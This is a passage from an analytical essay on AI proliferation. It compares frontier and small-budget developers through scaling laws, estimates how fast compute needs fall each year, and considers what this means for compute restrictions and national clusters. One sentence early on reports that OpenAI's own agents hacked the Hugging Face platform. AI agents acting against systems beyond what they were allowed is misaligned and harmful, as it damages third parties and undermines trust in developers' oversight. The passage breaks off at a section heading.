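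For dangers that strongly favour the attacker, Pilz and colleagues propose that governments prepare ways to restrict the spread of the capability itself, including moratoria on specific areas of research. This brings them close to MIRI's position. They come closer still on models that nobody can control, which leading developers could not rely on for defence. Even if every leading developer refused to deploy such a model, rising efficiency would let more and more others build one.

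They also consider a pause in which leading developers stop together. It would probably work only while few others could build the dangerous models, and the access effect would steadily increase the number who could. The leaders would in effect accept a limit on performance that didn't bind anyone who ignored the pause, such as the owner of a hidden cluster under MIRI's treaty.

### Dangers that leaders overlook or conceal

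Training a dangerous model first provides a useful warning only if the developer notices the danger in time. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may overlook capabilities without rigorous testing, and that some may become apparent only after the public has access. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its own agents from hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

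A developer that does notice a danger may have reasons to keep quiet about it. In early June 2026, the US government set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with it before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that executives who found a biological danger would hesitate to approach the government unless a rule required it. Pilz and colleagues would let governments require leading developers to share such information. That would reduce the temptation to keep quiet, but developers still could not report dangers they had failed to notice.

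So far, some leading developers have disclosed cyber dangers voluntarily. Besides the Mythos and cryptography announcements, OpenAI revealed in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned at first to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. These cases don't show how often developers choose not to disclose such dangers.

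Even prompt disclosure may not reach every government that needs it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. Countries without a leading developer may depend on such decisions to learn of a danger, and would then have less time to prepare.

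## The case that small budgets will catch up with the frontier

In Pilz and colleagues' account, the developer with the most compute always has the best model, but that model need not be much better than anyone else's. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the difference will eventually become small. They expect "meek" models, which are trained or run on a modest, constant budget, to approach the performance of the best models even if the leading developers keep increasing their spending exponentially.

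### Why the gap widens and then closes

The argument starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Gundlach and colleagues use

L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

where C is effective compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. The rest, the excess loss, shrinks slowly as C grows. Ten times as much compute removes only 30% of it, and halving it takes nearly 90 times as much.

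Suppose that a leader and a small developer both start with $1,000, enough for 10^20 FLOP, which gives each an excess loss of 0.85. Every year, cheaper chips give both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute go 2.8 times as far. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. Under the scaling law, the small developer's excess loss then falls by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%. After t years the gap between them is

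0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.34 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

At first the leader pulls away because it removes excess loss faster. Soon it has little left to remove, while the small developer still has plenty. The gap is widest when both are removing the same amount per year, which happens after

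log(log 14 / log 3.92) / (0.155 × log 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

From then on, the small developer gains more each year than the leader. The gap can never exceed the small developer's own excess loss, which tends towards zero.

Gundlach and colleagues count the years from when the small budget was still a leading one. For $1,000 that was 2017, so the leaders' advantage would have peaked around 2020. For a budget like GPT-2's, perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, they put the peak in the early to mid 2020s. These dates depend heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

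The small developer falls further behind the leader in time even as the gap in loss narrows. It needs 1.9 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one, so it reaches the leader's fifth-year loss only in its tenth year. The same assumptions therefore produce both the lengthening delay that Pilz and colleagues describe and the convergence that Gundlach and colleagues describe.

Catching up also requires algorithms to keep improving for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gap would hardly change if the leaders' investment stopped growing after five years, but they hold algorithmic progress constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If they are right, a slowdown among the leaders would eventually slow the small developers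 too.

### Evidence from benchmarks and prices

Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to models' MMLU scores to translate loss into abilities. The calculated gap in scores starts small, becomes large and then closes. The leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. This is a projection from the scaling law, and they had no record of a developer whose budget had stayed constant.

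In their most direct observation, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gap was widest in 2023–2024 and then narrowed sharply. But companies with large training budgets also sell cheap models, so this is weak evidence about what a cluster that must train its own models can achieve. When they used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, a result they call inconclusive. Top scores were also nearing the benchmark's ceiling. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 84% in December 2024, and its much stronger successor GPT-5 scored 87% eight months later.

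Open-weight models offer an indirect test of whether small budgets can catch up, since their developers usually have less money than the leaders, although their budgets do grow. So far, these models don't seem to be closing the gap. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models trailed the leaders by an average of three months and about 7 points between January 2023 and October 2025. In the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and 8 points. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't tune their models to.

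DeepSeek is closer to a developer with constant compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train in December 2024 and that V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 a year later. With about a quarter more compute, DeepSeek raised its index score from 133 to 146, almost level with OpenAI's o3 from the previous spring. The best model that month scored 154, so DeepSeek had caught up with a past frontier model, which is a weaker result than converging with the current one.

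### Measures with and without a ceiling

Loss on human text may be the wrong thing to compare. Gundlach and colleagues think models converge because predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities. They are unsure whether models that learn by trial and error or from their own synthetic data would also converge, because these models can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss may mean a large difference in ability, particularly in contests.

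All three later co-wrote *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), in which the conclusion depends on the measure. The paper compares a leader whose effective compute grows b-fold a year with a small developer whose compute grows a-fold, where b > a > 1. It calls a measure "meek" if the difference between their scores always tends to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers' scores approach the same value. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows). After many years, the logarithms of the two developers' compute are roughly t log b and t log a, and their ratio is constant. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, so a measure that grew exactly like log log C would keep a fixed gap. If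 a measure grows faster than that, as log C does, the leader's lead keeps growing.

Very few useful measures grow that slowly, so in practice what matters is whether a measure has a ceiling. The same ability can often be scored with or without one. If errors on a task in the example above are proportional to excess loss, the leader makes about half as many errors as the small developer when the gap peaks, and a seventh as many after ten years. The difference in success rates shrinks because both developers' models seldom fail by then, but the ratio between their error rates keeps growing.

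That ratio matters for long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step with probability p and cannot correct mistakes. The longest task it finishes with probability s has about

H = log s / log p

steps. For an even chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

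To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word, but the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. The constant p is a simplification, since models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering avoided that problem.

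A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures that length by how long the task takes a person. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely vary. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, so Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. Even a much slower rise, though, would keep the gap between small budgets and the frontier open.

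Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with METR's trend, in which the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months. They assume that a small developer starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then progresses 55% as fast. Their constants give these values:

| Measure | Leader, start of 2030 | Small developer, start of 2030 | Leader, start of 2040 | Small developer, start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
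| 50% time horizon | 320 hours | 8 hours | 46 million hours | 5,700 hours |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 98% | 65% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

By 2040, the two developers' models would be practically the same for someone who only needs four-hour tasks done, but very different for someone who wants the longest possible projects done. Fogelson and colleagues present the curves as an illustration rather than a forecast, and frontier models are already ahead of the curves. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at roughly 12 hours, while the constants used for the curves imply three hours.

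### Inference budgets and economic returns

People who only want to run models catch up faster than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed price per token buys a model with nine times as many effective parameters each year. Properly training a model nine times larger takes about 81 times as much compute, so users can soon afford to run the largest model that exists, and are then limited by its size. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though someone still has to train those small models and make them available.

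A developer can also use more computation on each answer. Fogelson and colleagues find that this mostly raises scores that have a ceiling, such as the share of problems solved after many attempts. METR's time horizon has no ceiling in theory, but even there extra computation per answer has so far brought sharply diminishing returns. A large budget for running models is more useful for doing many tasks at once. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much more a leading developer would earn by doing so, because the answer is economic and probably differs between industries.

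Revenue also determines whether the leaders can keep outspending everyone else. If customers stop paying more for better models, the leaders' compute will grow more slowly and the gap in compute may shrink. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, whereas the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. Customers who need only such tasks have less reason to pay for the frontier, but in a winner-takes-all market the best model gets the whole contract even if its lead is small.

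### Compute restrictions and fixed-size clusters

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from becoming ubiquitous. Like Pilz and colleagues, they see the period when large developers are far ahead as a chance to prepare, but they warn that small groups can also use this "governance window" to accumulate power. After that period, governments would have to monitor far more computers or regulate data, algorithms and research.

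Fogelson and colleagues narrow this conclusion to measures that have a ceiling. On those measures, export controls only delay a rival whose effective compute keeps growing, but on measures without a ceiling they can keep it behind permanently.

The small developer that Gundlach and colleagues describe can buy newer chips every year on the same budget, but a national cluster of fixed size can improve only through efficiency gains. Those gains are enough for the cluster to match any past model eventually. Convergence requires more, because the cluster's newest model would have to approach the current frontier, which is still advancing.

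Under the loss formula, catching up would be slow. If a leader has 20 times the reference cluster's compute, g stays at 3 and the leader's raw compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the gap in loss would widen for another 20 months, return to its present size after about four years and still be nearly half that size after ten. By then the leader would be using over 10^32 FLOP, far more than any training run on which anyone has checked the formula. If the leader's compute stopped growing today and g stayed at 3, the gap would halve about every four years.

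How much danger this adds depends on the type of harm. Some harms, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, depend mostly on whether a model crosses a capability threshold. For these, a cluster close to the frontier would be about as dangerous as the leader. Fogelson and colleagues point out that other harms may depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, how quickly, and how well the attack adapts to active defenders. On those measures, a state with a fixed-size cluster could fall further behind every year, even as its scores on ordinary benchmarks moved closer to the leader's.

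## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Every delay calculated so far depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Researchers have published estimates of g since 2020, and most of the estimates for language models have error margins wide enough to overlap.

### From image recognition to two methods

Hernandez and Brown made an early measurement in 2020. They re-implemented popular later models and measured how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. It fell faster in machine translation, where a transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

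Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied image classification, but fitted a statistical model to many published results instead of re-running old systems. They concluded that the required compute halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval, given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold. Hernandez and Brown's slower figure for images lies within this interval.

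Later work on language models mostly uses one of two methods. The first is direct comparison, in which a researcher picks a level of capability, lists the models that have reached it, and draws a line through the successive record lows in training compute. The slope of the line gives g. This method needs few assumptions, but only a handful of models set a record at any one level.

In a statistical fit, the researcher assumes a formula that relates capability to compute and date, fits it to all the models at once, and estimates g from the part that depends on the date. This uses far more models, but the estimate depends on how good the formula is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the method to how economists measure technical progress, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. What is left over also includes the effects of anything else that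 changed over the period.

Both methods need each model's release date, training compute and capability. Leading developers seldom publish their compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so few records are both long and consistent.

### The threefold estimate

The figure of 3 cited throughout the literature comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had the data needed for the fit: a publication date, parameter count, training data size, and loss on one of three standard text collections.

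Their starting point was a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

To represent better software, they assumed that every parameter and every token counts for more each year. N and D in the formula then grow exponentially with the date, even if the real numbers stay the same. The fit yields T_N, the time in which parameters become twice as effective, and T_D, the same for data. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a given loss halves in

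T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

If parameters took 28 months to become twice as effective and data took 12, for example, the requirement would halve every 8.4 months.

Their actual estimate was also 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to factors of 6.3 to 1.8. That interval assumes their preferred formula is right, but they tried about 90 versions. Pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gives 7.8 months, with an interval from 1.5 months (a factor of 256 a year) to 17.6 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the main interval with updated data and got factors of 1.5 to 64 a year, with the central estimate unchanged. The "3× a year" figure from this work is therefore a central estimate with a very wide range around it.

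Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues were cautious about compounding the rate. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, it implies a saving of about 22,000-fold, but they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They suggest that this is unsurprising, because early researchers probably never trained the huge, inefficient models needed for such a comparison. They also looked for a change in the rate at various dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of one, although they could have missed a modest change because of limits in their data.

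### Unequal software at different laboratories

The fit treats everyone who trains a model in a given year as having equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is plainly false and that the error may not average out, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

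If the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, their models have a low loss for two reasons, but the fit attributes all of it to the data. It therefore overestimates the value of data and underestimates software progress. But a company with much better methods might outperform its rivals with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more, while the rivals use more data to make up for weaker methods. The fit would then underestimate the value of data and overestimate software progress.

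To show the size of the problem, Whitfill simulated results for the real dataset sizes and dates, with software improving by 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when good methods tended to go with large datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they tended to go with small ones (−0.5). The exact figures depend on how much software quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

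One piece of evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent β measures how quickly loss falls as data grows. Experiments that hold the training method fixed put it at about 0.37, but the fit of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small would make the logarithmic growth rate, though not g itself, nine times too large. Correcting a growth rate of 0.99 a year (g = 2.7) would reduce it to 0.11 (g = 1.1). At that pace, the compute needed would take about 21 years to fall tenfold.

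Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. The full correction is hard to believe, because Hernandez and Brown re-ran models without fitting any exponent and still found compute savings of 1.7-fold a year for images and almost fourfold for translation. But the criticism shows that more data of the same kind would not settle how fast the compute requirement falls. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute and the algorithms.

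### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A year later, Ho and a mostly different group tried to measure progress in abilities instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and α describes how sharply scores rise on a particular benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Models that never took the same test can then share a scale, provided that enough others link them. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

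They then related capability to training compute C:

capability = k log C + b

The slope k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

g = e^(Δb / k)

To estimate k without mixing in software progress, they used families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods at several sizes, which avoids part of Whitfill's problem. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each.

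| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6 |

Because k is in the denominator of the exponent, a modest difference between estimates of k produces a fivefold difference in g. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no firm reason to drop it. Their headline figure of 6 therefore depends on twelve models from one company.

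Other reasonable choices raise or lower the estimate. Including models that the group had excluded as distilled gives 5. Estimating k from every model with a known compute gives 2.7, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This estimate is biased downwards because newer models have both more compute and better software, so the slope attributes some of the software's effect to compute. Fitting compute and date together in an ordinary regression gives 20, with an interval of 7 to 40. These two intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same collection of scores.

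Ho, Denain and colleagues also measured how much capability rose among models with roughly equal training compute, which is closer to the situation of a cluster that never grows. The median gain was 0.4 units a year, with individual results from 0.1 to 1.6. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the same scale. Around 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the reference cluster's 90-day run, the gain was only 0.2 units a year. With k = 0.168, the median gain corresponds to a g of about 11 and the 0.2 gain to about 3. The lower figure rests on nine models, too few to establish that progress is slower at that size.

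### Following the cheapest model at each level

In an appendix to the same paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues made a direct comparison by dividing the scale into ten overlapping bands and tracking the record-low compute in each. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the band, with a median of about 10. They considered this method less reliable than their main one. As an example of what can go wrong, they noted that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would compound to a factor of 244 million over a year.

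Scher, whose post drew the distinction between catch-up and frontier progress, thought the direct method should be the main one. It measures what people worried about proliferation want to know, and it uses more models than the twelve behind the figure of 6. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the 2025 version of the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the record lows in training compute.

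| Index score | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The median of these is 16. The "60×" in the post's title is a weighted geometric mean, which comes to 57. Scher chose the weights by judgement, favouring levels with more data and ignoring scores of 50 and above. The mean depends heavily on the row for a score of 45, and without it the same weights give about 25. The trend line for that score covers less than seven months and begins with Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with much less compute, according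 to Epoch AI's estimate.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on most tests. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold saving a year. Some of the improvement came from the newer model reasoning at length before it answers, which uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older, larger model.

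After allowing for the method's weaknesses and for earlier research, Scher settled on a catch-up rate of about 20, rather than 16 or 60, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Outliers and targeted training

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe that the developers of both models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching such a model with less compute is easy, so it is weak evidence of how fast the field is improving. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but still thought the average had changed a lot for an analysis that dropped only two models.

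Shah's broader complaint was that a sound method should not give answers as far apart as 2 and 30,000, or into the quadrillions when Scher included less certain compute estimates. The method also tends to exaggerate the rate of decline. It picks the model with the lowest compute at each capability level, so a model whose compute is mistakenly underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a few models.

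Even with perfect compute figures, benchmark scores may overstate how capable newer models are, because developers increasingly train for the tests and test questions leak into training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for training to the tests by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to about twice the compute with k = 0.168. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison would miss any leak that affected both groups of benchmarks.

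Reasoning models complicate the comparison further, because they shift some of the compute needed for a good answer from training to use. Running current models on the hardest work they can do takes significant compute, so comparing training compute alone overstates the saving. Shah concedes that the compute needed for use would hardly matter if a model could already do something catastrophic with as little of it as today's tasks take, but current models are some way from that.

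The two nearly agreed in the end. Shah accepted that a factor of 3 is too low for catch-up, and thought falls of 16- to 26-fold at several levels of the index were reasonable, if slightly high, for the compute needed to reach a benchmark score.

### A forecast without a result

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. In response, Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with a narrower interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

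The date has passed, but nobody appears to have settled either forecast, and scores on the index can no longer be compared directly with them because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests as models master them. Version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and changed the weights. It introduced version 4.2 on 4 September, weeks before the forecast fell due. The current version, 5.0.1, uses nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

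A score of 65 on the 2025 index has no fixed equivalent on these later versions, so Raschka (2026) keeps scores from different versions separate in a gallery of open models. Older and smaller models may never get a score on the newer versions. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 87 models that Raschka had matched to Artificial Analysis pages had a version 5.0 score.

Someone could still answer the question by giving the ten old tests to small models released before the deadline. They could also use Epoch AI's index, because its scale isn't reset when new benchmarks are added. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144, so they would look for the model with the least training compute that had reached 144 by 29 September 2026. The compute estimates would have to be good, since one mistakenly low figure could determine the result.

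The forecasts are informative even without a result. If the requirement had fallen only threefold, the cheapest qualifying model would have needed about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is inside Scher's interval but outside Shah's, so Shah, who criticized the 60-fold estimate, also expected a faster fall than threefold. Shah added that the cheapest qualifying model would probably exaggerate true catch-up progress.

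### Falling prices for running models

Prices provide evidence that does not depend on estimates of training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, counting both the number of tokens each model uses and the price per token.

Part of that came from cheaper chips and from companies cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, the group looked only at open-weight models, which tend to sell near cost because any company can offer them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the remaining fall was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

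Raw prices per token fall much faster. Scher found a weighted average of 82-fold a year, and Cottier and colleagues (2025) found 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level. These figures are poor guides to g, because the price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs, and it falls with anything that makes the service cheaper.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the adjusted figure of 3.2 is close to the 2.7 for pre-training and treats the agreement as a reason to pool them. But the cost of running a model can fall without any reduction in training compute. A developer can train a smaller model for much longer, so that it matches a larger one and is cheaper to use. By one estimate that the paper cites, making a model ten times cheaper to use this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. That is worthwhile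 for a company with millions of customers, but a national cluster trying to match a past model would find the smaller model harder to train. The price evidence makes a rate of about 3 more plausible for software in general, but it doesn't measure the training compute needed, which is what limits a cluster.

### Why post-training is hard to measure

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and, increasingly, to reason through difficult problems. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, and the estimates of g measure that progress badly.

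The 2024 study excludes post-training by design. Later studies use benchmarks, so their capability scores include the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures mostly reflect pre-training because developers publish so little about post-training compute. This can inflate g, because a new model that owes its high score to a large amount of uncounted post-training looks more efficient than it is.

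Most of the separate figures for post-training measure one-time gains rather than yearly rates. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, collected them for Epoch AI in February 2026. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that a single technique usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Ho and Berg (2025) found that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to roughly ten times more training compute on certain science and mathematics tests. Nobody knows how often to expect such gains. Anthropic's safety policy gives a yearly figure of threefold, but describes it as informal and doesn't explain how it was derived.

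If the Anthropic figure were right, and post-training gains multiplied the threefold gain from pre-training, the total would be ninefold a year. Ho's own best guess for all training compute is similar, at tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Ho suggests it could differ from one day to the next.

### The range of estimates

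| Estimate | What it covers | g | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification | 2.5 | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, pre-training only | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%), or 1.5–64 on updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, statistical fit | Benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 6 | 1–50 across families |
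| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct comparison | Benchmarks, mostly pre-training | 10 | 2–400 across levels |
| Scher, median | Benchmarks, catch-up | 16 | 2–30,000 across levels |
| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3.2 | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
| Ho, overall judgement | All training compute | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

These nine figures are not independent, because several use Epoch AI's compute estimates and Ho's judgement draws on most of the others. Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest the compute needed falls severalfold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it falls about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 suggests twofold to fivefold.

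Ho also sees a reason to doubt the higher numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not radically different in design, but a tenfold gain each year over the almost six years between them would imply a roughly million-fold gain in efficiency. Better data, distillation and methods that help mainly in large runs may account for much of the gap.

Researchers found new uses for these estimates in the second half of 2026 but apparently published no new measurement. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pooled earlier results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists several later publications but no new estimate of the rate since Ho's in February. Some papers still use the older figure of 3. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), for example, cites an estimate of 6 but uses 3 in its own calculation to be conservative.

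The direct measurements therefore end in 2025, and the rate may have changed since. AI now does more of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code representing a very high level of effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This may have sped up software progress, but more code does not necessarily make training more efficient.

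### The rate that applies to a national cluster

A state that wants to match a past frontier model can draw on the methods and models that others have published. The catch-up rate includes that help, so it is the right rate to use here. Scher and the direct comparison by Ho, Denain and colleagues come closest to measuring it. The familiar figure of 3 covers only the fall in pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well.

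The lower end of Barnett's range of 3 to 60 is a rate for pre-training, and the upper end is Scher's weighted average for catch-up, so the range does not measure the uncertainty about either quantity.

The measured catch-up rates are probably too high for a typical national cluster. They reflect whichever developer is most efficient at the time, and a state laboratory would need equally good staff and data to keep pace. Benchmark scores also overstate what the models trained with the least compute can do. A central value of about 10 seems reasonable for a cluster with access to other developers' models and methods. It is both the median of the direct comparisons by Ho, Denain and colleagues and Ho's later judgement, though neither is precise. A value of 20 is a plausible fast case. A value nearer 3 would suit a cluster without that access, for instance because a treaty has stopped the publication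 of research and the release of models.

The rate also depends on which model a state is trying to match. Shah suggested separate rates for catching up with models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, whose developers relied on sheer quantity of compute, and with the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. A state could match an inefficient model with far less compute soon after its release, but it would save less when matching a model that was efficient from the start. Developers of efficient models also usually keep their training compute secret, so the slower rate is harder to measure.

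## Whether the gains reach a cluster that never grows

Developers used more compute almost every year during the period in which researchers measured g. Some of the measured gain may have appeared only because training runs kept growing, and a fixed-size cluster would miss that part. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the size of that part in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by rebuilding the gains one innovation at a time. The group includes all three researchers who had argued that small budgets would catch up.

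### Small savings and a steeper curve

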